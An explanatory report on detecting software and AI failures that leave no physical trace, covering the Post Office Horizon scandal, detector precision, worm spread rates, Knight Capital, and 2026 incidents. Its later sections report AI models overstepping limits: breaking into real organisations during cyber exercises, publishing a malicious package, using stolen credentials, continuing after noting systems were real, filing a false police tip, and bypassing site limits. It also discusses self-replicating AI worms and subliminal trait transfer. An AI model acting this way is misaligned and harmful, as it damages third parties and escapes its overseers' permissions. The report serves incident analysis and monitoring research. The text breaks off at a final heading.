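# Detecting AI failures that leave no physical trace

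## What a computational failure is and what it leaves behind

A computational failure is a failure whose causes and first effects lie wholly in software, data or networks. For example, a program may calculate a wrong balance that other programs then use, someone may alter a record, or an AI model may open a system without permission. Nothing burns, leaks or makes anyone ill at the moment it happens. People mostly notice accidents through a physical trace, meaning a sign outside the computer's own records that people or sensors could detect, such as damage, illness, heat, a fall in pipe pressure or an unusual draw of electrical power. The earliest sign of a computational failure, if there is one, is usually in a computer record.

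The definition includes the word "first" because physical harm can follow a computational failure months or years later. By then, the failure may have affected thousands of accounts or machines.

The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests, over many steps. An agent can take those steps faster than a supervisor can read them. But the problem is older than agents, and one of the most thoroughly documented cases did not involve AI.

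### The Post Office Horizon system

Horizon is the accounting system of Post Office branches in the United Kingdom. The technology company Fujitsu and its predecessors built it. According to the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office began installing it in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, and branches still use a version of it.

Horizon kept a figure for what each branch should hold. When staff counted the cash and found less than that figure, the branch had a shortfall. But Horizon sometimes had what the later litigation called "bugs, errors and defects", which produced losses and gains that existed only in the accounts. Suppose a customer pays in £500 and a fault enters the payment twice. The till holds £500 more, but Horizon's figure rises by £1,000, so the branch appears to have lost £500 that never existed. Postmasters, who run branches under contract,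 typically had to cover such gaps themselves, as Worden and Emery noted in *Foundation Report*, an expert report for the litigation.

An audit could not settle the matter because the auditor compared the cash with Horizon's figure, which was itself wrong. Engineers use the word "invariant" for a relation that must hold if a system works correctly, such as "cash in the till equals the figure on the screen". A broken invariant shows that something is wrong, but not which side is wrong. The Post Office blamed the branch. The inquiry found that in each case the Post Office brought over a shortfall, it asserted outright or by implication that Horizon's data were wholly reliable. Courts also presume that computer evidence is accurate, a presumption that BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, wants the government to review. To rebut this presumption, a postmaster needed evidence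 from inside a system that other people controlled.

For one postmaster, Mr Butoy, an accounting figure quickly became a criminal charge. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations* describe an audit of his branch, after which the Post Office came to allege a shortfall of more than £200,000. Shortly after the audit, the Post Office suspended him and police arrested him. He pleaded not guilty, but in September 2008 the Crown Court convicted him on 10 of 11 counts, which together alleged that he had stolen about £206,000.

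The inquiry estimates that prosecutors across the United Kingdom relied on Horizon data to convict about 1,000 people, and charged another 50 to 60 who were not convicted. It warns that nobody can give an exact number, and some sources give lower totals; BCS, for instance, writes of more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 to autumn 2013, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland kept prosecuting for some years after that. Many thousands more people never went to court but were held responsible for losses that did not exist. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

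The usual measure of how long a fault took to find is the detection lag, the time from the first harmful act to the moment someone responsible recognises it. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived in their branches, and about 555 of them eventually sued together. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found a "material risk" that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as The Independent reported. The lag was about twenty years if measured to that ruling.

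By another count there was no lag, because the inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this. The detailed evidence for the finding about the Post Office will be in a later volume, which the inquiry's chair was still "some months away" from publishing in July 2026, according to Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. If the finding stands, most of the twenty years was spent getting an institution to admit a fault that people close to the system already knew about. A better monitor alone would probably not have made it admit the fault sooner.

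### Three kinds of failure

Horizon is one example of a wrong result that looks right. Another is a legal brief that a New York attorney filed in 2023, which cited six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that the attorney could not tell the real case names from the invented ones by reviewing them, because both looked like valid citations. Nobody had broken into anything and no program had crashed. To catch a failure like this, someone has to check the result against a source independent of whatever produced it, and in this case searching a law library for the six cases would have been enough.

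An unauthorised act in a computer system can go undetected when only the results are checked. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of tidying its customer database. The agent finds an administrator's password in a file and uses it to open the payroll system, where some of the addresses are more recent. The addresses it brings back are correct, so a check of the results would find nothing wrong. The password is valid, so the payroll system grants access as normal. The failure only shows up when someone compares what the agent did with what it had permission to do.

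The remaining kind is corrupted data or software that others copy. Bajaj describes a fault in TRL, Hugging Face's free software library for training language models. The training method needed a separate correction factor for each token (a word or piece of a word), but one faulty line used an average over the whole sequence. The library computed the model's updates wrongly for the entire run, yet the training loss, a running measure of the model's error, fell as it does in a normal run. A contributor discovered the fault when comparing the code with the specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3. A bug in a shared library reaches everyone who installs the faulty version, and fixing the library does not correct models already trained with it.

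A real incident can combine these kinds of failure. An agent that gets into a database without permission might alter a record, and other systems might then copy the altered record without detecting the change. The distinction still matters because a company can be good at catching one kind and have nothing in place to catch another.

### Where the evidence sits

"No physical trace" rarely means "no trace". Computers write a great deal down. A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes as it runs. A transcript is the stored record of one agent run: its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Account balances and network traffic are evidence too. In the payroll example, the transcript would contain the moment when the agent read the password file, the payroll system's log would contain a login from an administrator who was perhaps at home asleep, and the network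 would have carried traffic between two machines that normally have nothing to do with each other. (The machines also draw power and give off heat, but a false figure costs about as much of either as a true one.)

This evidence is useful only if someone recorded it and someone examines it. Horizon's faults were surprisingly well recorded. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, an appendix to the judgment (Fraser, 2019), lists them with the years in which they occurred. It dates the "Receipts and Payments Mis-match bug" to 2010, with most incidents between August and October. Nine years later, enough evidence remained to date most of the bug's incidents to a three-month span, yet the Post Office had continued prosecuting until 2013.

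People who check for failures can also miss them for more excusable reasons. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a fault they found while testing a gateway, software that passes requests from applications to several companies' language models. Two processes handling the same conversation each read the stored history, added a new turn and wrote the history back, so whichever wrote second erased the other's turn. The model then answered from a history with that turn missing. Every request returned the standard web code for success, and measures of delay, error rate and server health did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they happened to be running a separate test of whether a model stays in character over a long conversation, and the scores dropped when traffic was heavy.

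That was a silent failure in the full sense, meaning one during which no deployed alarm fires and every routine measure looks normal. Horizon was at most half silent, because the shortfalls were alarms, but the Post Office thought they indicated a problem with the postmasters. The gateway's fault still left a trace, since the stored history held fewer turns than the users and the model had produced. Comparing the two counts would presumably have exposed it.

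A failing component's report on its own status is not much use as evidence. Liu (2026) writes in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from a Shanghai technology company, that the failing component reported itself as working in every silent failure the paper covers. The paper's larger thesis, that agent systems drift into disorder as a sort of physical law, deserves considerable scepticism. The observation about self-reports is easier to accept, if only because a component that reported its own fault would usually have set off an alarm, and the failure would not have been silent.

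### Could anyone have seen it?

After a missed failure, the people responsible often want to know whether any monitor could have caught it. Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* offers a precise way to ask this. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, so its scheme is a proposal rather than an accepted standard, but its central distinction is useful.

Let M be the set of all measures that an organisation has actually deployed, and let s be the state the system is in. Bajaj defines a detectability function δ(s, M), which equals 1 if at least one of the measures gives a reading outside its normal range, and 0 if none does. A system is "evaluation-blind" when it is failing and δ(s, M) = 0. Now let M* be the larger set of every measure that the system's observable signals would allow someone to build. There are two possibilities:

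- The blindness is *incidental* if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1. A known kind of monitor would have revealed the failure, and nobody had installed it. Bajaj's example is a simple pattern search for personal data in a model's output that no one ever configured.
- The blindness is *structural* if δ(s, M*) = 0. No function of the available signals separates the failing system from a healthy one, and the only way forward is a new kind of measurement, such as paying people to judge the outputs.

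As long as M stays fixed, a blind failure can go on indefinitely. Bajaj says it surfaces when someone adds a monitor, when a person reads the outputs directly, or when the harm becomes visible somewhere else. The Horizon failure surfaced through the harm it caused.

The weak point in Bajaj's classification is that it depends on which signals M* includes. Bajaj classes the TRL bug as structural, arguing that no measurement during training could have revealed it without an outside specification. But that specification existed, and a contributor found the bug by reading it. If M* includes published specifications, the blindness was incidental. Horizon is ambiguous in the same way. A postmaster who could see only Horizon's own screen was close to structurally blind, but some Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs. (Bajaj also counts Horizon as an AI failure, which it was not.) A claim that "nothing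 could have caught this" therefore depends on which signals the speaker counted, and it's worth asking what they were.

### How good is a detector?

Installing the missing monitor introduces the problem of false alarms. Some detectors check invariants. Others do anomaly detection, which flags departures from a model of normal activity and needs no advance description of the failure. The same few numbers measure the performance of both kinds. In an invented example, a detector examines 1,000 agent runs, 20 of which are real failures.

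| | Real failures | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Detector raises no alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| All runs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real failures, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

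People tend to confuse the false-positive rate with precision, and the two can be very far apart. This detector is wrong about only one harmless run in twenty, yet three of its four alarms are false, simply because there are so many more harmless runs to be wrong about. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the relation is:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If failures become ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, 10,000 runs will still contain 20 failures and produce 16 correct alarms, but they will also produce 499 false ones. Precision falls to about 3%, so someone investigating every alarm will check about 32 for each real failure they find. Overall accuracy is also misleading. In the original 1,000 runs, the detector is right 947 times, while a broken detector that never raises an alarm is right 980 times.

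The Post Office was in effect treating each shortfall as an alarm that detected dishonesty. By insisting that Horizon's data were wholly reliable, it was claiming that the software caused no false positives. Checking that claim requires independent evidence about at least some of the cases, because nobody can tell from the alarms alone whether any were false.

None of these numbers accounts for time. A detector that flags the same 16 runs a month late has the same recall and precision as one that flags them at once. How much the delay matters depends on the failure's doubling time, which is how long the number of affected systems takes to double during early spread. A month's delay hardly matters if the doubling time is a year, but if it is a week, a four-week delay means about sixteen times as many affected systems.

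## How fast such a failure can spread

The time available to stop a spreading failure depends mainly on how quickly the number of affected systems doubles, and much less on how many systems are at risk. A simple growth equation that epidemiologists have long used for diseases shows why. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the equation to Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself) that spread among web servers in July 2001.

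Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already reached. Let K be the number of machines that each infected machine finds and infects per hour at the very start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still healthy. Later, a share a of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so its rate of new infections drops to K(1 − a). The infected share therefore grows at the rate:

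da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

While a is tiny, the last factor is close to 1 and the growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K hours. As a approaches 1, the worm runs out of new machines and the growth stops. The result is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

For Code Red's first outbreak, Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. In 2003, the same three researchers and three colleagues put the doubling time at 37 minutes, so these estimates are rough. When the worm became active again on 1 August, K had fallen to about 0.7, which implies a doubling time of about an hour. The drop apparently came from server owners fixing slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the intervening eleven days. Those repairs also slowed the worm's spread to machines that had not been fixed.

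In the model, any machine can reach any other, and nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. The first assumption is false where firewalls block connections, and it would also be false in a company whose AI agents can each contact only a few others.

### The time budget

Suppose a failure starts on n₀ systems, and the owner decides that N affected systems is the most they can tolerate. Getting from n₀ to N takes log₂(N / n₀) doublings, so with doubling time D:

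time available = D × log₂(N / n₀)

Growing from one system to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. The table also gives the time to reach 1,000 systems, and the time left if the first alarm came only then.

| Doubling time | From 1 to 1,000 systems | From 1 to 75,000 systems | Left if the first alarm comes at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 1 min 25 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 16 hours | 6 hours |
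| 1 week | 10 weeks | 16 weeks | 6 weeks |

The last column gives the time available to investigate the alarm, decide what to do and do it. A person who reads reports once a week could probably respond in time if the doubling time is a week, but only software could if it is 8.5 seconds. Tolerating ten times as many affected systems adds just 3.3 doublings, while halving the doubling time halves the time available.

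The formula ignores the flattening at the top of the curve, which matters when N is a large part of everything at risk. If only 75,000 vulnerable machines existed, the logistic curve would have reached half of them after 16.2 doublings and 90% after about 19.4. The simple formula therefore slightly overestimates the speed of spread, which is safer than underestimating it.

### Slammer and Knight Capital

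The shortest doubling time in the table is a measurement of Slammer, also called Sapphire, a worm that began infecting computers running Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. A fuller analysis by the same team, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and called that a lower bound. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw.

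Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The logistic curve, with 8.5-second doublings, would have reached that level in under three minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, explains part of the difference by showing that the 8.5-second figure describes roughly the first 40 seconds. Code Red's copies waited for each target to reply before moving on, but Slammer's copies sent themselves out as fast as their internet connections allowed. After about three minutes, they were sending more than 55 million probes a second and competing with one another for bandwidth, which slowed them down.

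The worm carried no harmful instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks. As a result, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which is quick by human standards. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues concluded that it did nothing to limit the number of infected machines, because almost every susceptible machine already had the worm.

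Some failures don't double. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American stockbroker Knight Capital produced errors at a high but roughly steady rate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the episode in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that, on the eighth server, still turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, and it could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

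The time available to stop a failure like this is the tolerable damage divided by the rate of damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so if they had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. Nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits.

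Knight's failure was very visible once the market opened at 9:30. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. But from about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old function. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before trading began, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control checks an invariant, and the check would have failed almost immediately.

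### Routes of spread

Software engineers have had years to learn from Slammer and Knight. AI has added routes for a failure to spread between systems, and the growth curve fits some of these routes badly.

**Self-copying code** is the route that the curve describes best, and researchers are now testing whether AI models could use it. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment with an AI-driven worm on a sealed network of eight simulated devices. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, one model reached all eight devices in four of five trials, though the researchers had deliberately made breaking in easy. That model was also far too big to run on the cheap gadgets such a worm might infect. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*,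 noted that the model ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, so it was not really copying itself.

Anthropic's researchers expect a real AI worm to spread slowly, "with a doubling time of days", according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* At three days per doubling, it would take about seven weeks to spread from one device to 75,000. The estimate is shaky. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reported that it was based on one type of gadget and one past botnet (a network of hijacked devices), and that an outside academic cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work.

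A test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gives a faster figure. Its agent averaged about 50 minutes per successful copy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. If every copy kept up that pace, reaching 75,000 would take about 13 or 14 hours. The pace may well not hold outside the test, because Palisade chose vulnerable targets and real ones would presumably often withstand an attack.

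In Anthropic's tests, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts succeeded more often, with success rates rising from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones, Scripps News reported. The standard model treats K as constant, but if K rises as the copies learn, a time budget calculated from the first few hours of an outbreak will be too long.

A failure can spread through a shared supplier or update when the affected systems download it themselves. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, was attempting a security exercise that its instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity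 evaluations* (2026), the package was available for roughly one hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

The package reached fifteen systems in an hour, or one every four minutes on average, but that rate doesn't give a doubling time because the package did not copy itself. Anthropic later added that a single instance of the model had done everything, including publishing three versions, with no help from other agents. The count mostly reflects how many machines happened to install an obscure new package in that hour, and a popular package would have reached far more.

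Other malware has combined this route with self-copying. In May and June 2026, two waves of it moved through software packages, as SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reported. The first compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads between them. (Those downloads show how popular the packages were. They aren't a count of infected machines.)

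An ordinary faulty update spreads as fast as customers install it, and many install updates automatically, so n₀ in the formula is already large when the failure begins. If 10,000 systems install a bad update at once, the number reaches 75,000 in fewer than three doublings. Most of the time to detect the fault is before the release, or during a trial release to a small group.

A mistaken belief or a bad plan can spread between AI agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. The largest known example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models and data. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports, citing figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack,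 which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

A harmful course of action can involve hundreds of agents within days. These totals can't give a doubling time because they don't show when each agent joined. They also don't distinguish agents that followed a message from agents that would have tried the same thing alone, which is possible when all the agents are in the same kind of test. A message can travel instantly, but the receiving agent still has to act on it, so a model of the spread would need to include the share of agents that do.

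**Training data.** In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers discard anything badly formatted or possibly connected to the trait. They train a "student" with the same base model on what remains, then test whether it has started to prefer cats.

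Traits have often passed from a teacher model to its student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found some transmission in every task it tested, but the strength varied enormously. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. The student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a replication, found a larger effect in the Qwen models than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

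Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also trained its students with LoRA, so its positive results don't show that the effect occurs without it. If the effect does depend on LoRA, a developer who trains the whole model has less to worry about.

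A failure passed on through training data starts slowly but could spread very widely. Each step needs a new training run and a developer who chooses to use the data, which can take anything from hours to months. But one popular teacher model could supply many student models, and each student could then serve many users. Reading the training data for its meaning would not reveal the problem. Nobody seems to have measured a doubling time for this kind of spread outside the laboratory, and passing on a favourite animal is very different from passing on a dangerous trait.

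### Can a failure be both fast and quiet?

For self-copying code, there is good reason to expect fast failures to reveal themselves and quiet ones to be slow. Each copy has to look for new victims, and most attempts fail, but every attempt creates traffic, so a faster search creates more traffic. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues suggested that defenders could detect fast worms automatically by the unusual traffic of infected machines. They warned that a worm moving only along ordinary connections would be slower but much harder to see. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers expect the same trade-off for AI worms, which would have to send models of several gigabytes to each new device.

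Failures that involve no attacker can be just as obvious, even without sophisticated monitoring. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that in November 2026 technical faults disrupted the US Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft.

A noisy failure can still be over before anyone reacts, as Slammer was. It is also harder to trace if the noise stops quickly, as it would with a worm that spread at full speed and then went dormant. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would likely have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

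The argument is weakest for shared updates, which don't have to search for machines to reach because customers' machines request them. The traffic looks the same whether the update is good or bad, and it isn't unusual for an update to reach 75,000 systems overnight. People will notice by morning if the update crashes machines, but if it slightly changes a few results, the failure could spread quickly without being noticed.

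An invented example shows how quiet. Suppose 75,000 companies use the same program to check invoices. Each company processes 1,000 invoices a day, and the program normally gets about 10 of them wrong. A faulty update adds one more error a day. Chance alone moves the daily count up or down by about three, so a single company would need around 90 days of records before the increase clearly stood out. Anyone who could add up the errors of all 75,000 companies would see about 825,000 on the first day instead of 750,000, when chance accounts for a variation of only about 900. The failure would be almost invisible to each customer and obvious to a supplier with pooled figures. (This assumes that someone finds and counts the errors at all, and that the customers' errors are independent of one another.)

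None of the cases above is a clear example of a failure that was fast, quiet and large. The PyPI package comes closest, though on a small scale. It reached 15 systems within an hour, and Anthropic learned of it only by reviewing old transcripts in July. The incidents in that first review affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. However, PyPI's automated defences did catch the package itself.

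The faulty line in the TRL training library was quiet and came through a shared supplier, as a fast and quiet failure would. Whether it spread fast depends on how many people trained models with the faulty version and how soon they installed it. Horizon's faults also reached many branches through one supplier, but the installation took more than two years. Another candidate is fast16. Clark's newsletter links to a report on it by the security researchers SentinelLABS, whose title describes "High-Precision Software Sabotage" five years before Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. If the dating is right, the sabotage may have been very quiet for a long time, but its age alone doesn't show how quickly it spread.

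The lack of a clear example is weak evidence that such failures don't happen. Slammer and Knight are well documented because their effects were obvious. If a faulty update had slightly shifted results on thousands of systems, and a later version had happened to correct it, probably nobody would have recorded it.

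## How long recent failures went unnoticed, and who noticed them

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents did things that nobody had authorised. They gave enough dates to work out, at least roughly, how long each incident went unnoticed. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest times possible.

| Incident | First harmful act | Date recognised | Who recognised it | Detection lag |
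|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system | January | August | Anthropic | 182–242 days |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic | 85–114 days, for the earliest |
| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI | 44–74 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July; 20 July | Hugging Face; then OpenAI | At most 5 days; 9 days |
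| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 72 days |

The attack on Hugging Face has by far the shortest lag, and it is the only case here in which the victim clearly noticed first. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, so its staff must have recognised it within five days. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The attack was also conspicuous, with hundreds of agents taking part, whereas one copy of a model acted alone in each attack in Anthropic's incidents. This fits the idea that large, fast failures tend to be easy to notice. But it is only one case, and Hugging Face may watch its systems more closely than most organisations do.

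The time to detection is least certain for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of the incident in August, but someone at the portal may have noticed it earlier.

### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

The two longest lags in the table have the same cause. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well it can break into computers. The model has to get into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built the four exercises in which the incidents happened. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the set-up, so all four had the accidental internet connection that made the PyPI upload possible.

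SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the January incident in most detail. The model mistakenly gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which knocked the target offline and made the exercise impossible. It tried to give up, but a flaw in the exercise prevented it from quitting. It then found the open route to the internet, got into a third party's system, and used a password stored there to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's private information. The session ended only because the model ran out of computing budget.

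An attempt to abandon a task is unusual, so a simple alarm for it might have prompted someone to look. The model's written reasoning would have helped less. SecurityWeek reports that in 87% of it the model treated the systems under attack as part of the exercise, and in just 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party.

In another incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model wrote at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

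The third model, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's web application. Strangers scan machines on the public internet all the time, so activity that would have stood out inside a company's own network was much less conspicuous there. This model eventually noticed that the machine it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran it from points earlier in the same transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so the good ending may have been luck. (The remaining incident was Claude Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI.)

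Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, though they could have found it just by trying to load a public web page from inside the exercise. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental. Anthropic acknowledges that several measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reviewing the transcripts or network records more thoroughly.

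On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The evidence for the earliest had been in storage for at least twelve weeks, but finding it took about a day. The delay therefore mostly reflects how long nobody had searched for these failures, and is very weak evidence of how hard they were to detect.

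Anthropic notified the three victim organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The techniques were basic, such as guessing weak passwords, and organisations vulnerable to them may also be less likely to notice an intrusion.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent, partly for speed. According to Anthropic, it missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling documents that METR, an outside investigator, had requested. They included the January incident, which had the longest lag in the table. A far wider search afterwards found nothing else as severe.

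Understanding the incidents also took longer than noticing them. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' values, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September, 47 days after the first discoveries, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have relied on what Claude said about its own beliefs. Anyone who had accepted the July explanation and closed the case would have fixed the connection but not the models' behaviour.

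METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR also published a report on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

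### A test in which failure was common

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed similar behaviour in its own testing and published a report on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

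Failures occurred in 21% of AISI's runs, but in only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading five transcripts at random would have had about a 71% chance of picking at least one bad run from AISI's set, and about a 1 in 4,700 chance from Anthropic's. Spot checks by a conscientious person can work for failures as common as AISI's, but are close to useless for failures as rare as Anthropic's.

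AISI's case also shows a limit of checking for open connections. An alarm for unexpected internet access won't go off if the access is intentional. The monitor needs a list of the systems the agent may touch, and those had never been specified in Anthropic's exercises.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The technically simplest incident took more than two months to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street where the killing took place, and left the contact details blank. The page gave no description of a suspect, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, a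 Ukrainian article that relays a Bloomberg report.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the company had not forbidden submitting forms. A monitor that compared the model's actions with that list might well have allowed the tip. A person would see at once whether a false witness statement counts as "destructive", but a rule-based check might fail to determine this.

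The police site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Officials did not explain why, so people outside the department can't tell whether false content or just an empty contact field triggered the filter. Either way, the filter prevented the harm, but nobody learned from it that an AI model was sending false statements to the police. The department did not know about the message until Anthropic reported it on 7 October, and then found it in its records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

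Similarly, PyPI's defences removed the malicious package without Anthropic finding out. A website's filter protects that website, but the agent can keep going, and the next website may have no filter. According to the Ukrainian article, the model also submitted 20 applications for American visas through the State Department's website during the same testing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, puts the sensitive forms in one of four categories of misbehaviour. The others are running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a token or fee that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the web-fetching tool. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. Outsiders can't really check that judgement,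 because Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some of the details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Who was in a position to notice

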